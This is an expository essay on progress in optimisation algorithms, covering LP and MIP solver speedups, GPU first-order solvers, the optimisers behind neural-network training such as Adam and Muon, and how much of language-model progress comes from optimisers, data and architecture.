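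This procedure is called branch and bound. Hard problems may require solving millions of linear programs, because each split can lead to further splits. A faster method for linear programs speeds up every subproblem, but the largest gains have come from solving fewer of them. On one test problem in Koch and colleagues' study, the old solver took 268 seconds to solve 16,768 subproblems, while the new one, on a new computer, solved a single subproblem and finished in a tenth of a second. Across nine such examples, newer hardware and algorithms together gave speedups of 33-fold to 43,725-fold.

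Better algorithms made solving mixed-integer programs about 50 times faster on average between 2001 and 2020. Hardware also became 20 times faster, for a total speedup of about 1,000 times, so a task that used to take 15 minutes takes less than a second.

Little of the ninefold gain for linear programs came from new theory. For each problem, Koch and colleagues compared the fastest of three old solvers with the fastest of five new ones. They note that a given algorithm within one solver often did not speed up at all, but users could choose a faster one. Bixby also saw little progress in algorithms for linear programs after 2004.

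### Problems that the old solvers never finished

A speed-up is a ratio of two running times, so it cannot be calculated for a problem that the old solver never finishes. MIPLIB 2017, a public library of mixed-integer programs, has a benchmark set of 240 problems. There were 149 that no old solver could solve within a day, even on a modern computer. The new solvers took an average of 104 seconds on those. Koch and colleagues' factor of 50 excludes these 149 problems, so it understates progress.

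Including problems that the old solver never finishes makes the average speed-up depend on how long the researchers wait. Suppose a new solver takes 10 seconds on each of two problems, while the old one takes 100 seconds on the first and never finishes the second. If the researchers stop the old solver after an hour and record 3,600 seconds, the speed-ups are 10 and 360, with a geometric mean of 60. If they wait 24 hours, the mean rises to 294.

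On the MIPLIB problems, the measured speed-up is 37 with a one-hour time limit and 335 with a 24-hour limit. Some studies also penalise unsolved problems. If each one is counted as taking a hundred times the 24-hour limit, the "speed-up" is 8,125. Koch and colleagues therefore report the factor of 50 separately from the number of newly solvable problems.

Other biases favour the new solvers, because developers tune them on public test problems and people rarely add a problem to a test library if it was easy from the start. Unfinished runs are less of a problem for linear programs, because the old solvers could eventually solve nearly all the test problems that fitted in memory.

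### CPLEX 6.5 and the backlog of theory

Mixed-integer solvers improved unusually quickly in the late 1990s, when programmers put decades of published mathematics into commercial code. Much of that mathematics concerned cutting planes, which are extra constraints that rule out fractional plans without ruling out any whole-number ones.

The bakery problem needs only one new constraint. Adding its oven and flour constraints, x + 2y ≤ 7 and x ≤ 6, gives 2x + 2y ≤ 13, or x + y ≤ 6.5. Since x and y must be whole numbers, this tightens to x + y ≤ 6. The fractional plan, x = 6 and y = 0.5, violates the new constraint. Once the solver adds it, the linear program gives the correct answer, x = 5 and y = 1, without any splitting.

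Dantzig and two colleagues used cutting planes in 1954 to find the shortest tour of 42 cities, and Ralph Gomory worked on general methods from 1957. Other mathematicians extended the theory in the 1970s and 1980s. But commercial solvers relied on branch and bound and used few of these techniques until 1998, when Bixby and his colleagues worked through the unused research for CPLEX 6.5.

CPLEX 5.0, from 1997, took almost an hour and 489,870 subproblems to solve one of Bixby's supply-chain problems, for example. CPLEX 11.0, from 2007, added 215 cutting planes and solved it in 0.63 seconds with 12 subproblems. The planners had fixed part of the schedule in advance because the full model was too hard to solve. Solvers can now handle the full model in about 100 seconds, and the resulting plan is 20% better.

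Bixby's chart of successive CPLEX versions marks two releases, one from 1994 with a mature form of the simplex method and another that used the backlog of theory. The chart's scale for a single release stops at tenfold, so neither release brought a larger speedup than that. An earlier study by Bixby and others found a total speedup of about 12 times between CPLEX 5.0 and CPLEX 8.0, which was released in 2002. For problems that had taken more than 27 hours, the speedup was 528 times.

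Multiplying the gains of all versions between 1991 and 2007 gives a 29,530-fold speed-up, or about 90% a year. At that rate, even a tenfold jump equals 3.6 years of progress, well below the ten-year threshold for a substantial discontinuity.

A slower estimate of the trend makes the jump larger in years. Koch and colleagues report that Andrea Lodi compared the first and last of these versions directly and found a speed-up of 67.9 times. Time limits probably explain much of why this figure is lower. The 1991 version solved only 15% of the test problems within 30,000 seconds, so most of its recorded times are far too short. Neighbouring versions have more solved problems in common, so multiplying their gains avoids part of this error. Lodi's figure implies growth of 30% a year, and at that rate a tenfold jump equals 8.7 years of progress. Both growth rates include the jump itself, so progress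 before 1998 may have been slower and the jump worth more years. CPLEX 6.5 could therefore be a borderline case.

Later gains came in smaller steps. Between 2009 and 2016, six successive releases made Gurobi 43 times faster on mixed-integer programs, with individual speedups of 2.2, 1.9, 1.3, 1.7, 1.9 and 2.5 times.

### Progress in other algorithms

Grace looked at six areas and found that progress was mostly smooth over periods of a few years. Chess programs gained about 50 rating points a year over four decades, and Go programs gained about one stone a year over three decades. Roughly half the improvement came from hardware. The largest number factored grew by 5.5 digits a year. In her set of physics simulations, algorithms contributed about as much as hardware. Accuracy in machine learning rose more and more slowly, although progress on some vision tasks had recently sped up.

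Smooth averages can hide sudden changes on individual problems. Programs for Boolean satisfiability, which look for true-or-false values that satisfy a set of logical conditions, became 5 to 15% faster each year. But over two years, some problems took almost as long as before, while others took a tiny fraction of the time. Grace also found that some versions of mixed-integer solvers gained more than five times as much as others.

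Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, found far more uneven progress. They used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms, each solving one type of problem, such as sorting a list. About half the families had improved little or not at all. Another 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, because a much better method had replaced one whose running time grew exponentially. Algorithms improved in large, rare steps, averaging only 1.44 per family after the first algorithm, while hardware improved smoothly.

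Sherry and Thompson's results differ from Grace's partly because they measured progress differently. Sherry and Thompson counted improvements in the worst-case number of operations, which changes only when somebody proves a new result. Grace mostly used the measured performance of programs, which also improves through many small engineering changes. The ellipsoid method would count as a giant step only in a study of theory. CPLEX 6.5, by contrast, achieved a large practical gain from theory that had accumulated over forty years.

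The value of an algorithmic improvement also depends on the amount of data. Suppose a new method needs n × log₂(n) operations for n items instead of n². It is about 100 times faster with a thousand items and about 50,000 times faster with a million. In Sherry and Thompson's data, the typical algorithm family improved by 6% a year for problems with a thousand items but by 28% a year for problems with a billion. At the smaller size, 18% of the families improved faster than hardware, and at the larger size 43% did. An algorithm that gives little benefit at first can therefore become important decades later, once datasets are large enough.

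### Linear programming on graphics processors

In 2020, Koch and colleagues knew of no leading solver that used graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used to train most neural networks. The usual methods for linear programs need complicated calculations on tables that are mostly zeros, and ordinary processors (CPUs) handle these calculations better. A different approach reached commercial solvers within four years.

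PDLP, a research solver from 2021, is a first-order method, which uses only slopes. It needs many more steps than an interior-point method, but each consists mainly of simple multiplications that a GPU can do in parallel. Lu and Yang (2025) report in *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* that the basic method solved 113 of 383 test problems to an accuracy of one in ten thousand within 100,000 steps, and that adding restarts, rescaling and adaptive step lengths raised this to 371.

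The first GPU version, cuPDLP.jl, appeared in November 2023. It solved those problems in an average of 12 seconds, compared with 67 for the original CPU program. By April 2024 the makers of COPT, HiGHS, cuOpt and Xpress had all adopted the approach.

The next table compares cuPDLP.jl and r²HPDHG, a faster variant, with Gurobi's interior-point method on a CPU. The times are averages in seconds. Presolve simplifies a problem before the main algorithm runs, for example by removing redundant constraints.

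| Accuracy and preparation | cuPDLP.jl | r²HPDHG | Gurobi |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in ten thousand, no presolve | 12.0 | 8.6 | 14.9 |
| One in ten thousand, with presolve | 7.4 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| One in a hundred million, no presolve | 32.4 | 24.8 | 16.5 |
| One in a hundred million, with presolve | 22.1 | 18.1 | 5.0 |

The GPU programs were faster only when a rough answer was acceptable and Gurobi ran without presolve. Turning presolve off is useful for comparing methods but misleading for comparing products, because buyers normally use it. The GPU also had about a hundred times the CPU's peak arithmetic speed and cost far more.

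First-order solvers have since improved rapidly. Lu, Peng and Yang (2025) report in *cuPDLPx* that their solver is 7.1 to 8.4 times faster than cuPDLP.jl on problems from MIPLIB, and 9.9 to 11.5 times faster on a benchmark set that the mathematician Hans Mittelmann maintains. On the 49 problems in Mittelmann's set, Baicev, Park and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-Accelerated Algorithm Hedging for Linear and Quadratic Programming*, found that Gurobi's interior-point method was 4.1 times slower than their new solver at low accuracy and 2.4 times slower at high accuracy. They too ran Gurobi without presolve in this comparison. *D-PDLP* (2026) reports that cuPDLPx took 2.13 times as long as the commercial solver COPT on a version of the same benchmark.

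Baicev and colleagues also exploit the unevenness between problems. Their solver runs up to 16 variants of its method at once and stops when the first one finishes, because nobody knows beforehand which will be fastest. On one set of 138 smaller problems with quadratic objectives, this made it 5.5 times faster at low accuracy than running a single variant. The variant placed first by default was the fastest only six times.

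Baicev and colleagues' tests include 52 convex learning problems built from real data tables. Half are lasso problems and half use a form of regression that is less sensitive to outliers. At low accuracy, which is often enough for machine learning, their solver took 1.57 seconds on average, while the fastest interior-point solver, which also ran on a GPU, took 3.56 seconds. At high accuracy, their solver was only 1.2 times as fast.

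GPUs help most with enormous problems. One called zib03, with 29 million variables, took 139 days to solve the first time, in 2009. Koch and colleagues report that newer software on a large CPU machine took 16.5 hours. A GPU solver has since done it in under 15 minutes, though such solvers usually give less exact answers. *Distributed Linear Programming on GPU Clusters at Extreme Scale* (Deza, Dey and Van Hentenryck, 2026) reports solving a problem with 1.185 billion variables in 9.9 minutes on eight GPUs. The published time on a 32-core CPU machine was 21.06 hours, about 128 times as long. The paper's largest problem had 13.6 billion variables, around 8,000 times as many as the largest that Bixby's computer could handle in 1999.

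Smaller problems may gain nothing from GPUs. *gpuGEM* (2026) compares a GPU solver with Gurobi on ten biological models. The GPU solver was 1.6 to 2.5 times faster on three large models, but Gurobi was more than a hundred times faster on a much smaller one. Adding more GPUs may not help either. In a test by Deza and colleagues, 4,000 steps on a shipping problem took 107 seconds with one GPU and 113 seconds with four, because the chips had to spend time exchanging data.

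### A tenfold speed-up in years of progress

Koch and colleagues' ninefold gain in algorithms for linear programs over 20 years is growth of 11.6% a year. At that rate, an overnight tenfold speed-up would equal

20 × ln(10) ÷ ln(9) = 20 × 2.303 ÷ 2.197 ≈ 21 years

The same gain is worth a different number of years in each series.

| Series | Total gain | Yearly growth | An overnight tenfold gain equals |
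|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-program algorithms, 1987–2001 | 1,000 | 64% | 4.7 years |
| Linear-program algorithms, 2001–2020 | 9 | 12% | 21 years |
| Mixed-integer algorithms, 2001–2020 | 50 | 22% | 12 years |
| Hardware, 2001–2020 | 20 | 16% | 15 years |
| Linear programs, hardware and algorithms, 2001–2020 | 180 | 30% | 8.9 years |

A tenfold gain in algorithms for linear programs would have been unremarkable in the 1990s, but after 2020 it would easily count as a substantial discontinuity. Progress had become so slow that even a threefold gain would equal ten years of progress at the slower rate.

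By this measure, the tenfold improvement from cuPDLP.jl to cuPDLPx, a later GPU solver, looks like a jump of about 18 years, after subtracting the three years it took. But most users already had something better than cuPDLP.jl, so the lead over Gurobi is more relevant to them. That lead depends on new hardware as well as new algorithms, so the combined growth rate of 30% a year is the fairer standard. The 4.1-fold lead on Mittelmann's problems then equals 5.5 years of progress, and the lead may be smaller or absent when Gurobi can use presolve. For the problem with 1.185 billion variables, the 128-fold gain equals nearly 19 years, although part of it comes from using eight expensive chips instead of one CPU machine. Users with problems of that size experienced something close to a sudden jump, while those with ordinary scheduling problems may have noticed no change.

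## What convex theory contributes to training neural networks

A neural network's loss function is not convex, so the proofs behind fast convex solvers do not apply to it. Engineers still train almost all large models with optimisers that were developed from convex theory. Controlled experiments suggest that since 2012 better optimisers have cut the computation needed to train a language model by less than a factor of three, a small part of the total gain from better methods and data.

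### Why the loss is not convex

A two-layer network with one weight per layer, a and b, predicts a × b × x for an input x. If the only training example is x = 1, y = 1, the squared error is (ab − 1)². The error is zero at a = b = 1 and at a = b = −1, but it is 1 halfway between them, at a = b = 0. The graph therefore rises above the straight line between two of its points, so the error is not a convex function of the weights. The squared error is convex in the prediction, but it loses convexity in the weights because the network multiplies them together.

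Larger networks have the same problem. If a layer has 1,000 units, there are more than 10^2,500 ways to order them, along with their weights, without changing any prediction. Every reordered copy of a well-trained network has the same low loss, but averaging the weights of two copies usually gives a much worse network.

Without convexity, a slope of zero does not show that training has found the lowest loss. In the example, the slope is zero at a = b = 0, so gradient descent stays there if it starts there. With small steps it also ends up there from a = 0.1, b = −0.1, although a tiny random change would send it towards one of the solutions. As *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) notes, training may reach only a local minimum or some other point where the slope is zero. The slope also does not limit how much lower the loss could go, so a program cannot use it to decide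 when to stop. In practice, separate training runs of a large network usually end with similar losses, but no general theorem guarantees this.

### Three sources of error

Finding the exact minimum of the training loss is often unnecessary anyway. In a 2007 paper, Léon Bottou and Olivier Bousquet divided a model's avoidable error on new data into three parts:

- Approximation error comes from the form of the model, as in the earlier example of a straight line fitted to y = x².
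- Estimation error comes from training on a limited sample.
- Optimisation error comes from stopping before the training loss reaches its minimum.

According to *Stochastic, Distributed and Federated Optimization for Machine Learning* (2017), more data lowers the estimation error but makes each pass through the data slower, so reducing the optimisation error takes more computing. If computing time is fixed, a developer who wants a more exact minimum has to use fewer examples or a simpler model, according to *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016). Either choice can raise the total error.

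The house-price model from the earlier example has 1,000 weights and a condition number of 10,000. Suppose a developer has unlimited sales records but only 20 seconds on the same computer, enough to compute 100 million single-house gradients. The estimation error is about the number of weights divided by the number of houses, or 1,000 ÷ n for n houses. As before, the figures leave out constants.

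| Method | Houses | Passes | Estimation error | Optimisation error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nesterov's acceleration | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10% | about 0 | 10% |
| Nesterov's acceleration | 145,000 | 690 | 0.69% | 0.10% | 0.79% |
| Nesterov's acceleration | 1 million | 100 | 0.10% | 37% | 37% |
| Variance reduction | 9 million | 11 | 0.011% | 0.002% | 0.013% |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 100 million | 1 | 0.001% | 0.010% | 0.011% |

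With 10,000 houses, the accelerated method finds the minimum almost exactly, but the sample is too small. With a million houses, there is time for only 100 passes, and the method stops far from the minimum. Even the best compromise between sample size and number of passes leaves about 70 times as much error as one pass of stochastic gradient descent, which takes imprecise steps but uses a new house for each one.

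Variance reduction does about as well, though the comparison leaves out constants. *Stop Wasting My Gradients* (2015) explains that a developer using such methods with limited time must choose between processing a new example, which reduces the estimation error, and revisiting an old one, which reduces the optimisation error.

Imprecise steps lose their advantage when data is scarce. If only 10,000 sales records existed, no method could get the error much below 10%, and a precise solver would easily finish in the time available. The best optimiser therefore changed as datasets grew. *The NeurIPS 2018 Test of Time Award* (Ukhanova, 2018) describes how researchers in the early 2000s turned from neural networks to support vector machines, which they trained with quadratic programming, another form of convex optimisation. Doubling the number of examples at least quadrupled the training time.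 Stochastic gradient descent was an old method with a poor convergence rate, but the time it takes for one pass grows only in proportion to the data.

Bottou and Bousquet's analysis assumes that the form of the model is fixed. In classical theory, a richer model has less approximation error but more estimation error, because it fits chance patterns in the sample. But enlarging a neural network can reduce both errors, as *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition* (2023) points out, so developers with plenty of data can use spare computing power to train a bigger model instead of finding a more exact minimum.

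### From online convex optimisation to Adam

Modern optimisers give each parameter its own step length, an idea that came from a theory of repeated decisions called online convex optimisation. In each round a learner chooses weights and then sees a convex loss, which an opponent may have picked. The learner's regret is its total loss minus the total for the best fixed weights, chosen with hindsight. In 2003 Martin Zinkevich proved that gradient descent keeps regret below a constant times √T after T rounds, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. If each training example counts as a round, a method with low regret also trains a convex model well in one pass.

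John Duchi, Elad Hazan and Yoram Singer used this theory to design AdaGrad in 2011. It changes each parameter by

−η × gradient ÷ √(sum of the parameter's squared gradients so far)

Suppose a language model has one weight for the word "the", which appears in every sentence, and another for a rare word, and that every appearance produces a gradient of size 1. After 10,000 sentences, each update moves the weight for "the" by only η/100, while the rare word's weight moves by η when the word first appears. With AdaGrad, the model therefore learns more from each appearance of a rare word, which is useful because many patterns in language are rare.

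AdaGrad's sum can only grow, so its steps keep shrinking. This suits a convex problem, but in a neural network the best step length for a parameter may change during training. Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced in 2014, replaces the sum with a running average that gives old gradients less and less weight. It also averages the gradient itself, which smooths out noise:

average square = β × (old average square) + (1 − β) × gradient²

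change = −η × (average gradient) ÷ √(average square)

Kingma and Ba included a proof that Adam has low regret on convex problems. In 2018 Sashank Reddi and colleagues found an error in the proof and gave simple convex problems on which Adam fails. Suppose x must lie between −1 and 1 and the slope of the loss repeats the pattern 3, −1, −1. The slopes add up to +1, so the best fixed choice is x = −1. With β = 0.1 and no averaging of the gradient, Adam divides the large slope by a large number and the small slopes by small ones. The three steps are −1.05η, +0.76η and +0.97η, so x drifts to the worst point, +1. With β = 0.999, a more common value, the divisor hardly changes and x moves the right way.

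Engineers kept using Adam because it worked well on neural networks, where the theorem would not have applied anyway. A version called AdamW, which also shrinks the weights slightly at every step, was the standard optimiser for language models for most of the following decade.

### Convex theory and the learning rate

Convex theory predicts surprisingly well how changes in the learning rate affect the training of a language model. In one common schedule, engineers hold the rate constant for perhaps 80% of the steps and then lower it steadily to zero, a phase called the cooldown. The loss falls sharply soon after the cooldown begins. In *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling*, Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues (2025) compared real loss curves with a theoretical limit on the error of stochastic gradient descent for convex functions. For a model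 with 210 million parameters, the two had nearly the same shape, including the sharp fall.

With a constant learning rate, chosen as well as possible, the error after T steps is at most

(D × G ÷ √T) × √(1 + H)

D is the distance from the starting weights to the solution and G is the largest typical size of a gradient. H is the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/(T − 1), which grows like the logarithm of T. For 50,000 steps, the factor √(1 + H) is 3.5. If the last fifth of the run is a cooldown, the theorem replaces that factor with a constant of about 2.7, which lowers the limit by 24%.

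Schaipp and colleagues then used the theory to choose learning rates. According to the theory, the best rate falls to 52.5% of its old value when a run doubles in length, and to 37.5% when it becomes four times as long. In tests on models with 124 and 210 million parameters, cutting the rate this way lowered the final loss by about 0.01 compared with keeping the old rate, which would have needed 6 to 7% more training to match it. The theory also predicted that a schedule that falls steadily from the start needs about twice the learning rate of one with a 20% cooldown, and the experimental results matched this almost perfectly.

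Nobody has fully explained this agreement. The theorem covers stochastic gradient descent, while the language models were trained with Adam or AdamW. The theorem also cannot show why one optimiser beats another. Schaipp and colleagues cite research suggesting that a neural network's loss may be close to convex in the regions where it is trained. They also reproduced the sharp fall on a convex problem with only two parameters, so a sudden drop in training loss can come from the learning-rate schedule alone.

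### Shampoo and Muon

AdaGrad and Adam adjust each weight separately, although the weights in a layer act together as a matrix, a rectangular table of numbers. Correcting fully for how the weights interact would require a table with an entry for every pair of weights, which would be far too large to store. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights, so its table would have 280 trillion entries. In 2018 Singer, one of AdaGrad's designers, and two colleagues introduced Shampoo, which approximates this table with one small matrix for the layer's inputs and another for its outputs. Together the two matrices have only 33.6 million entries. Singer and his colleagues also proved a regret guarantee for Shampoo on convex problems.

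Muon, which Keller Jordan and others introduced in 2024, is simpler. Any matrix is equivalent to a rotation, then stretching along perpendicular directions, then another rotation. Muon averages recent gradients, as Adam does, then changes all the stretching factors in the result to 1. If the average gradient has factors of 10 and 0.1, for example, both become 1, so a weak direction changes as much as a strong one. Shampoo would produce the same kind of update if it used only the latest gradient.

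Each Muon step approximately solves a small convex problem. Among all matrices with no stretching factor above 1, it picks the one most closely aligned with the average gradient. Computing the factors exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates the answer with a few rounds of matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do quickly. Engineers usually keep AdamW for parameters that this method does not suit, such as the table that turns tokens into numbers.

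Several developers have adopted Muon for large models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4, all from Chinese companies, and repeats the claim that Muon needs about half as much computing as AdamW.

### How much faster the new optimisers are

Careful tests have found much smaller gains than the claimed factor of two. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared AdamW with ten other optimisers on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They tuned each optimiser's settings separately and measured speed-up by how many more tokens AdamW would need to reach the same loss. The best optimisers all used matrices, as Shampoo and Muon do, but their speed-up fell from 1.4 times for the smallest models to 1.1 times for the largest.

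Many earlier comparisons had used a poorly tuned AdamW. Wen and colleagues made training up to twice as fast by changing only AdamW's learning rate in a popular recipe for a model with 100 million parameters. A new optimiser tested against the old recipe could therefore appear to double the speed without being better than well-tuned AdamW. Comparisons made partway through training were also unreliable, because the loss curves often crossed as the learning rate fell.

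At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon had slightly lower loss than AdamW but did not score better on tests. Models trained on 193 billion tokens averaged 66.98% on ten benchmarks with Muon and 67.15% with AdamW. Wen and colleagues extrapolated from their results to predict that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

A change in how training controls the size of the weights seems to prevent much of this decline. In many layers of a modern network, doubling all the weights in a matrix leaves the predictions unchanged, so only the matrix's direction matters. As the matrix grows, a step of the same length turns it less. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called Hyperball that fixes the size of both the matrix and the update, so the learning rate directly sets how far the matrix turns. At 1.2 billion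 parameters, Muon with Hyperball was 20 to 30% faster than AdamW, compared with about 10% for ordinary Muon. At 8 billion, its final loss was 0.04 lower than AdamW's, but this result is less reliable because the researchers chose the settings for both optimisers by hand.

The size of the gain also depends on whether the optimisers are compared on equal data or equal training time. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) reports that Muon beat AdamW in all 20 paired comparisons on equal amounts of data, using small language and image models. Given equal time, AdamW was still ahead on the language models, because Muon's extra calculations took more than half the training time. Better code can reduce this overhead, and Wen and colleagues cite work that brought it under 10%. Muon was also more sensitive to its settings. When the researchers picked settings at random from a prepared list, Muon's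 expected shortfall from its best result was 13.7%, compared with 7.5% for AdamW.

Muon's advantage may be easier to see after fine-tuning, a further round of training on examples of the desired behaviour. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) compares models with 1.2 billion parameters that used the same optimiser in both stages. After long initial training, the Muon model scored 33.8% on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 27.8% for the AdamW model, and 36.2% on one programming test, compared with 27.0%. These gaps are surprisingly large, given that Wen and colleagues found no benefit from Muon at this model size. It is unclear how much of the difference comes from fine-tuning and how much from the choice of tests.

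### The optimiser's share of algorithmic progress

*Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that the computing a language model needs to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. The central estimate for the whole period is a 22,000-fold reduction.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of this gain by removing improvements from a small language model one at a time. Most of the improvements saved little computation. Switching from plain stochastic gradient descent to Adam was among the more useful, but it reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two, and the saving did not seem to grow with the amount of computation used. The improvements also overlapped, so together they made training 7.9 times more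 efficient, rather than the 21.7 times obtained by multiplying their separate gains.

Two other changes helped more as models grew. The first was replacing the LSTM, an older network that reads text one token at a time, with the Transformer, the design behind modern language models. In the experiments, the Transformer's advantage grew from 8-fold at a high loss to 29-fold at a lower loss, which took more computing to reach. Extrapolated to the amount of computing typical of notable models in 2023, the advantage was 352-fold. The second change was Chinchilla's better balance between model size and data, which contributed a further 3.7-fold gain. All the smaller improvements together contributed 2.6-fold, for a total gain of about 3,360-fold.

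Because the gains multiply, each one's share is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of the total gain. The two large changes account for ln(352 × 3.7) ÷ ln(3,360), or 88%. A twofold gain from Adam would account for ln(2) ÷ ln(3,360), or 9%, so on these figures the optimiser's share is smaller than that.

The 352-fold figure is uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues' largest Transformer had only 29 million parameters, and over such a long extrapolation, a small error in the slope of a fitted line produces a large error in the estimate. Anson Ho, a researcher writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, called the extrapolation heroic because it covered about five orders of magnitude. The two large changes still kept a majority share when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the slopes by 25% in either direction.

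Measured algorithmic progress can continue without new inventions if an old one becomes more valuable as computing grows. Steven Byrnes gives an example in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). Suppose nobody changed the Transformer between 2018 and 2025, but its advantage over the LSTM was ten times larger at the computing scale of 2025 than at that of 2018. A study that compared each year's models with an LSTM would find a tenfold gain in algorithms over those seven years, while one that compared them with the 2018 Transformer would find none.

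Byrnes guesses that changes to the core learning method, including optimisers, have improved efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year, apart from the Transformer itself and the correction to its balance of data and parameters. He wrote the analysis quickly and says he has never trained a language model. To check his guess, he looked at nanochat, a small modern model that matches GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 and training nanochat costs $73, a 600-fold reduction. He suggests that it could be made up of

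6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning methods) × 2.5 (more efficient code) × 8 (better data) = 600

Only the total is measured. Byrnes chose the four factors to show that his account is plausible, so they are not separate evidence for it.

### Better algorithms or better data

Better data may explain much of what researchers call algorithmic progress. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) pointed out that the Chinese model Qwen3 has almost the same design as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. He attributed the improvement mainly to larger and better-targeted training data. He offered little detailed evidence, but proposed testing this by training old and new designs on both old and new data.

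Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took one published recipe and one public dataset to represent each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on the combinations, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Going from the oldest dataset to the newest reduced the computing needed by a factor of 12.0, while going from the oldest recipe to the newest reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The recipes include changes to network design and much else besides the optimiser, so the optimiser must account for only part of the 3.7.

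The two gains overlapped here too. Multiplied together, they would give a 44-fold improvement, but Patel and Han report a joint improvement of 1.57 times a year, or about 15-fold over six years. It is therefore hard to say exactly how much of the improvement came from data.

| Source | Period | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2012–2023 | Loss on standard texts | 22,000-fold gain |
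| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Loss | 3,360-fold gain, 88% of it from two changes |
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | 2018–2026 | Informed guess | Under 10-fold from core learning methods after the Transformer |
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | Scores on ten benchmarks | 12-fold from data, 3.7-fold from recipes |

These results conflict less than they seem to. Patel and Han's oldest recipe, GPT-2, was already a Transformer, and they found the best balance of model size and data for every recipe. Their experiment therefore left out both changes that Gundlach and colleagues considered most important. For the remaining changes to the model, both teams found gains of less than tenfold at small scale.

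The choice of measure explains another part of the conflict. Training data full of mathematics problems may greatly improve scores on a mathematics test but do little to reduce loss on a fixed collection of ordinary text. Gundlach and colleagues did not test datasets. They used published research to estimate a gain of up to threefold, but left it out of their total because it was too uncertain. Benchmarks have the opposite bias, because developers choose training data that resembles the tests. In Patel and Han's study, a dataset rich in scientific papers and computer code did worse than an older one made of ordinary web pages, probably because the benchmarks consisted mostly of general questions in English.

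The 12-fold gain may not apply to the largest models either. Patel and Han used at most 10^19 arithmetic operations per training run, about a thousandth of the amount in the 2023 runs to which Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated. A small model has little capacity for useless text, so careful filtering may help it more. In the Epoch AI newsletter, Ho argues that data quality and the growing value of a few old inventions both matter. Ho's best guess for total progress, including training after the initial stage, is 10-fold a year, with a range of 2-fold to 50-fold.

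In all of these accounts, optimisers play only a small direct role. If Adam cut the compute needed for training by a factor of two and Muon with Hyperball cut it by a further factor of 1.3, together they would cut it by a factor of 2.6. With training compute doubling every five months, developers would have got the same benefit by waiting seven months.

This calculation leaves out another benefit of a good optimiser, which is that it helps training use many processors at once. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to train a larger Transformer by stochastic gradient descent with more than 128 examples per step. If each example has 2,048 tokens and each step takes a second, training on 15 trillion tokens would take 1.8 years, however many processors were available. With 25 million tokens per step, it could take a week. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that Muon works better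 than AdamW with very large batches, in tests on models with 30 and 72 billion parameters. An optimiser that saves little arithmetic can therefore still make a very large training run practical.

None of these breakdowns explains the most recent progress at the leading companies. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed OpenAI's published loss figures for 13 of its models, tested on the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. Better optimisers, better data and more computing could each have contributed, but the loss figures alone don't show how much.

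## How steady inputs can produce sudden results

A model's loss can fall smoothly for years while its success on a task goes from almost zero to nearly complete. This can happen in at least four ways. Small gains on each step multiply over a long task. Some scoring rules give no credit for near misses. A network can learn a skill abruptly partway through training. And data or hardware can accumulate for years before someone finds a method that uses them.

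### Long tasks

If a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the result, it completes t steps with probability p^t. For 50 steps:

0.90^50 ≈ 0.5%

0.99^50 ≈ 60%

A gain of nine percentage points per step turns a model that almost always fails into one that usually succeeds. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find the longest task, H, that a model completes with a chosen success rate s:

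H = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

The table applies both formulas to a model whose error per step halves with each row. The last column sets s at 50%.

| Error per step | Success on 50 steps | Success on 500 steps | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | about 0 | 7 |
| 5% | 8% | about 0 | 14 |
| 2.5% | 28% | about 0 | 27 |
| 1.25% | 53% | 0.2% | 55 |
| 0.63% | 73% | 4% | 111 |
| 0.31% | 86% | 21% | 222 |

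Success on 500 steps stays near zero for most of the table and then rises sharply, while the last column doubles with each row. Sinha and colleagues point out that the length of software task leading models could complete had been doubling every seven months, and that this is compatible with smaller and smaller gains per step.

Compounding makes success rise more steeply, but the rise may still take years. Suppose the error per step fell in proportion to the data term in Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, with β = 0.28. Cutting the error from 10% to 1% would then require about 3,700 times as much data. That would take more than nine years if data grew 2.4-fold a year, as language datasets do, and about 40 years if it grew 23% a year, as world storage does. Errors on real tasks need not follow that term. If accuracy per step went from 90% to 99% sooner, success would also rise correspondingly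 faster.

Researchers can check whether compounding explains a jump by grading each step separately. If it does, accuracy per step should rise smoothly, and longer tasks should become possible later than shorter ones, at points the formula predicts.

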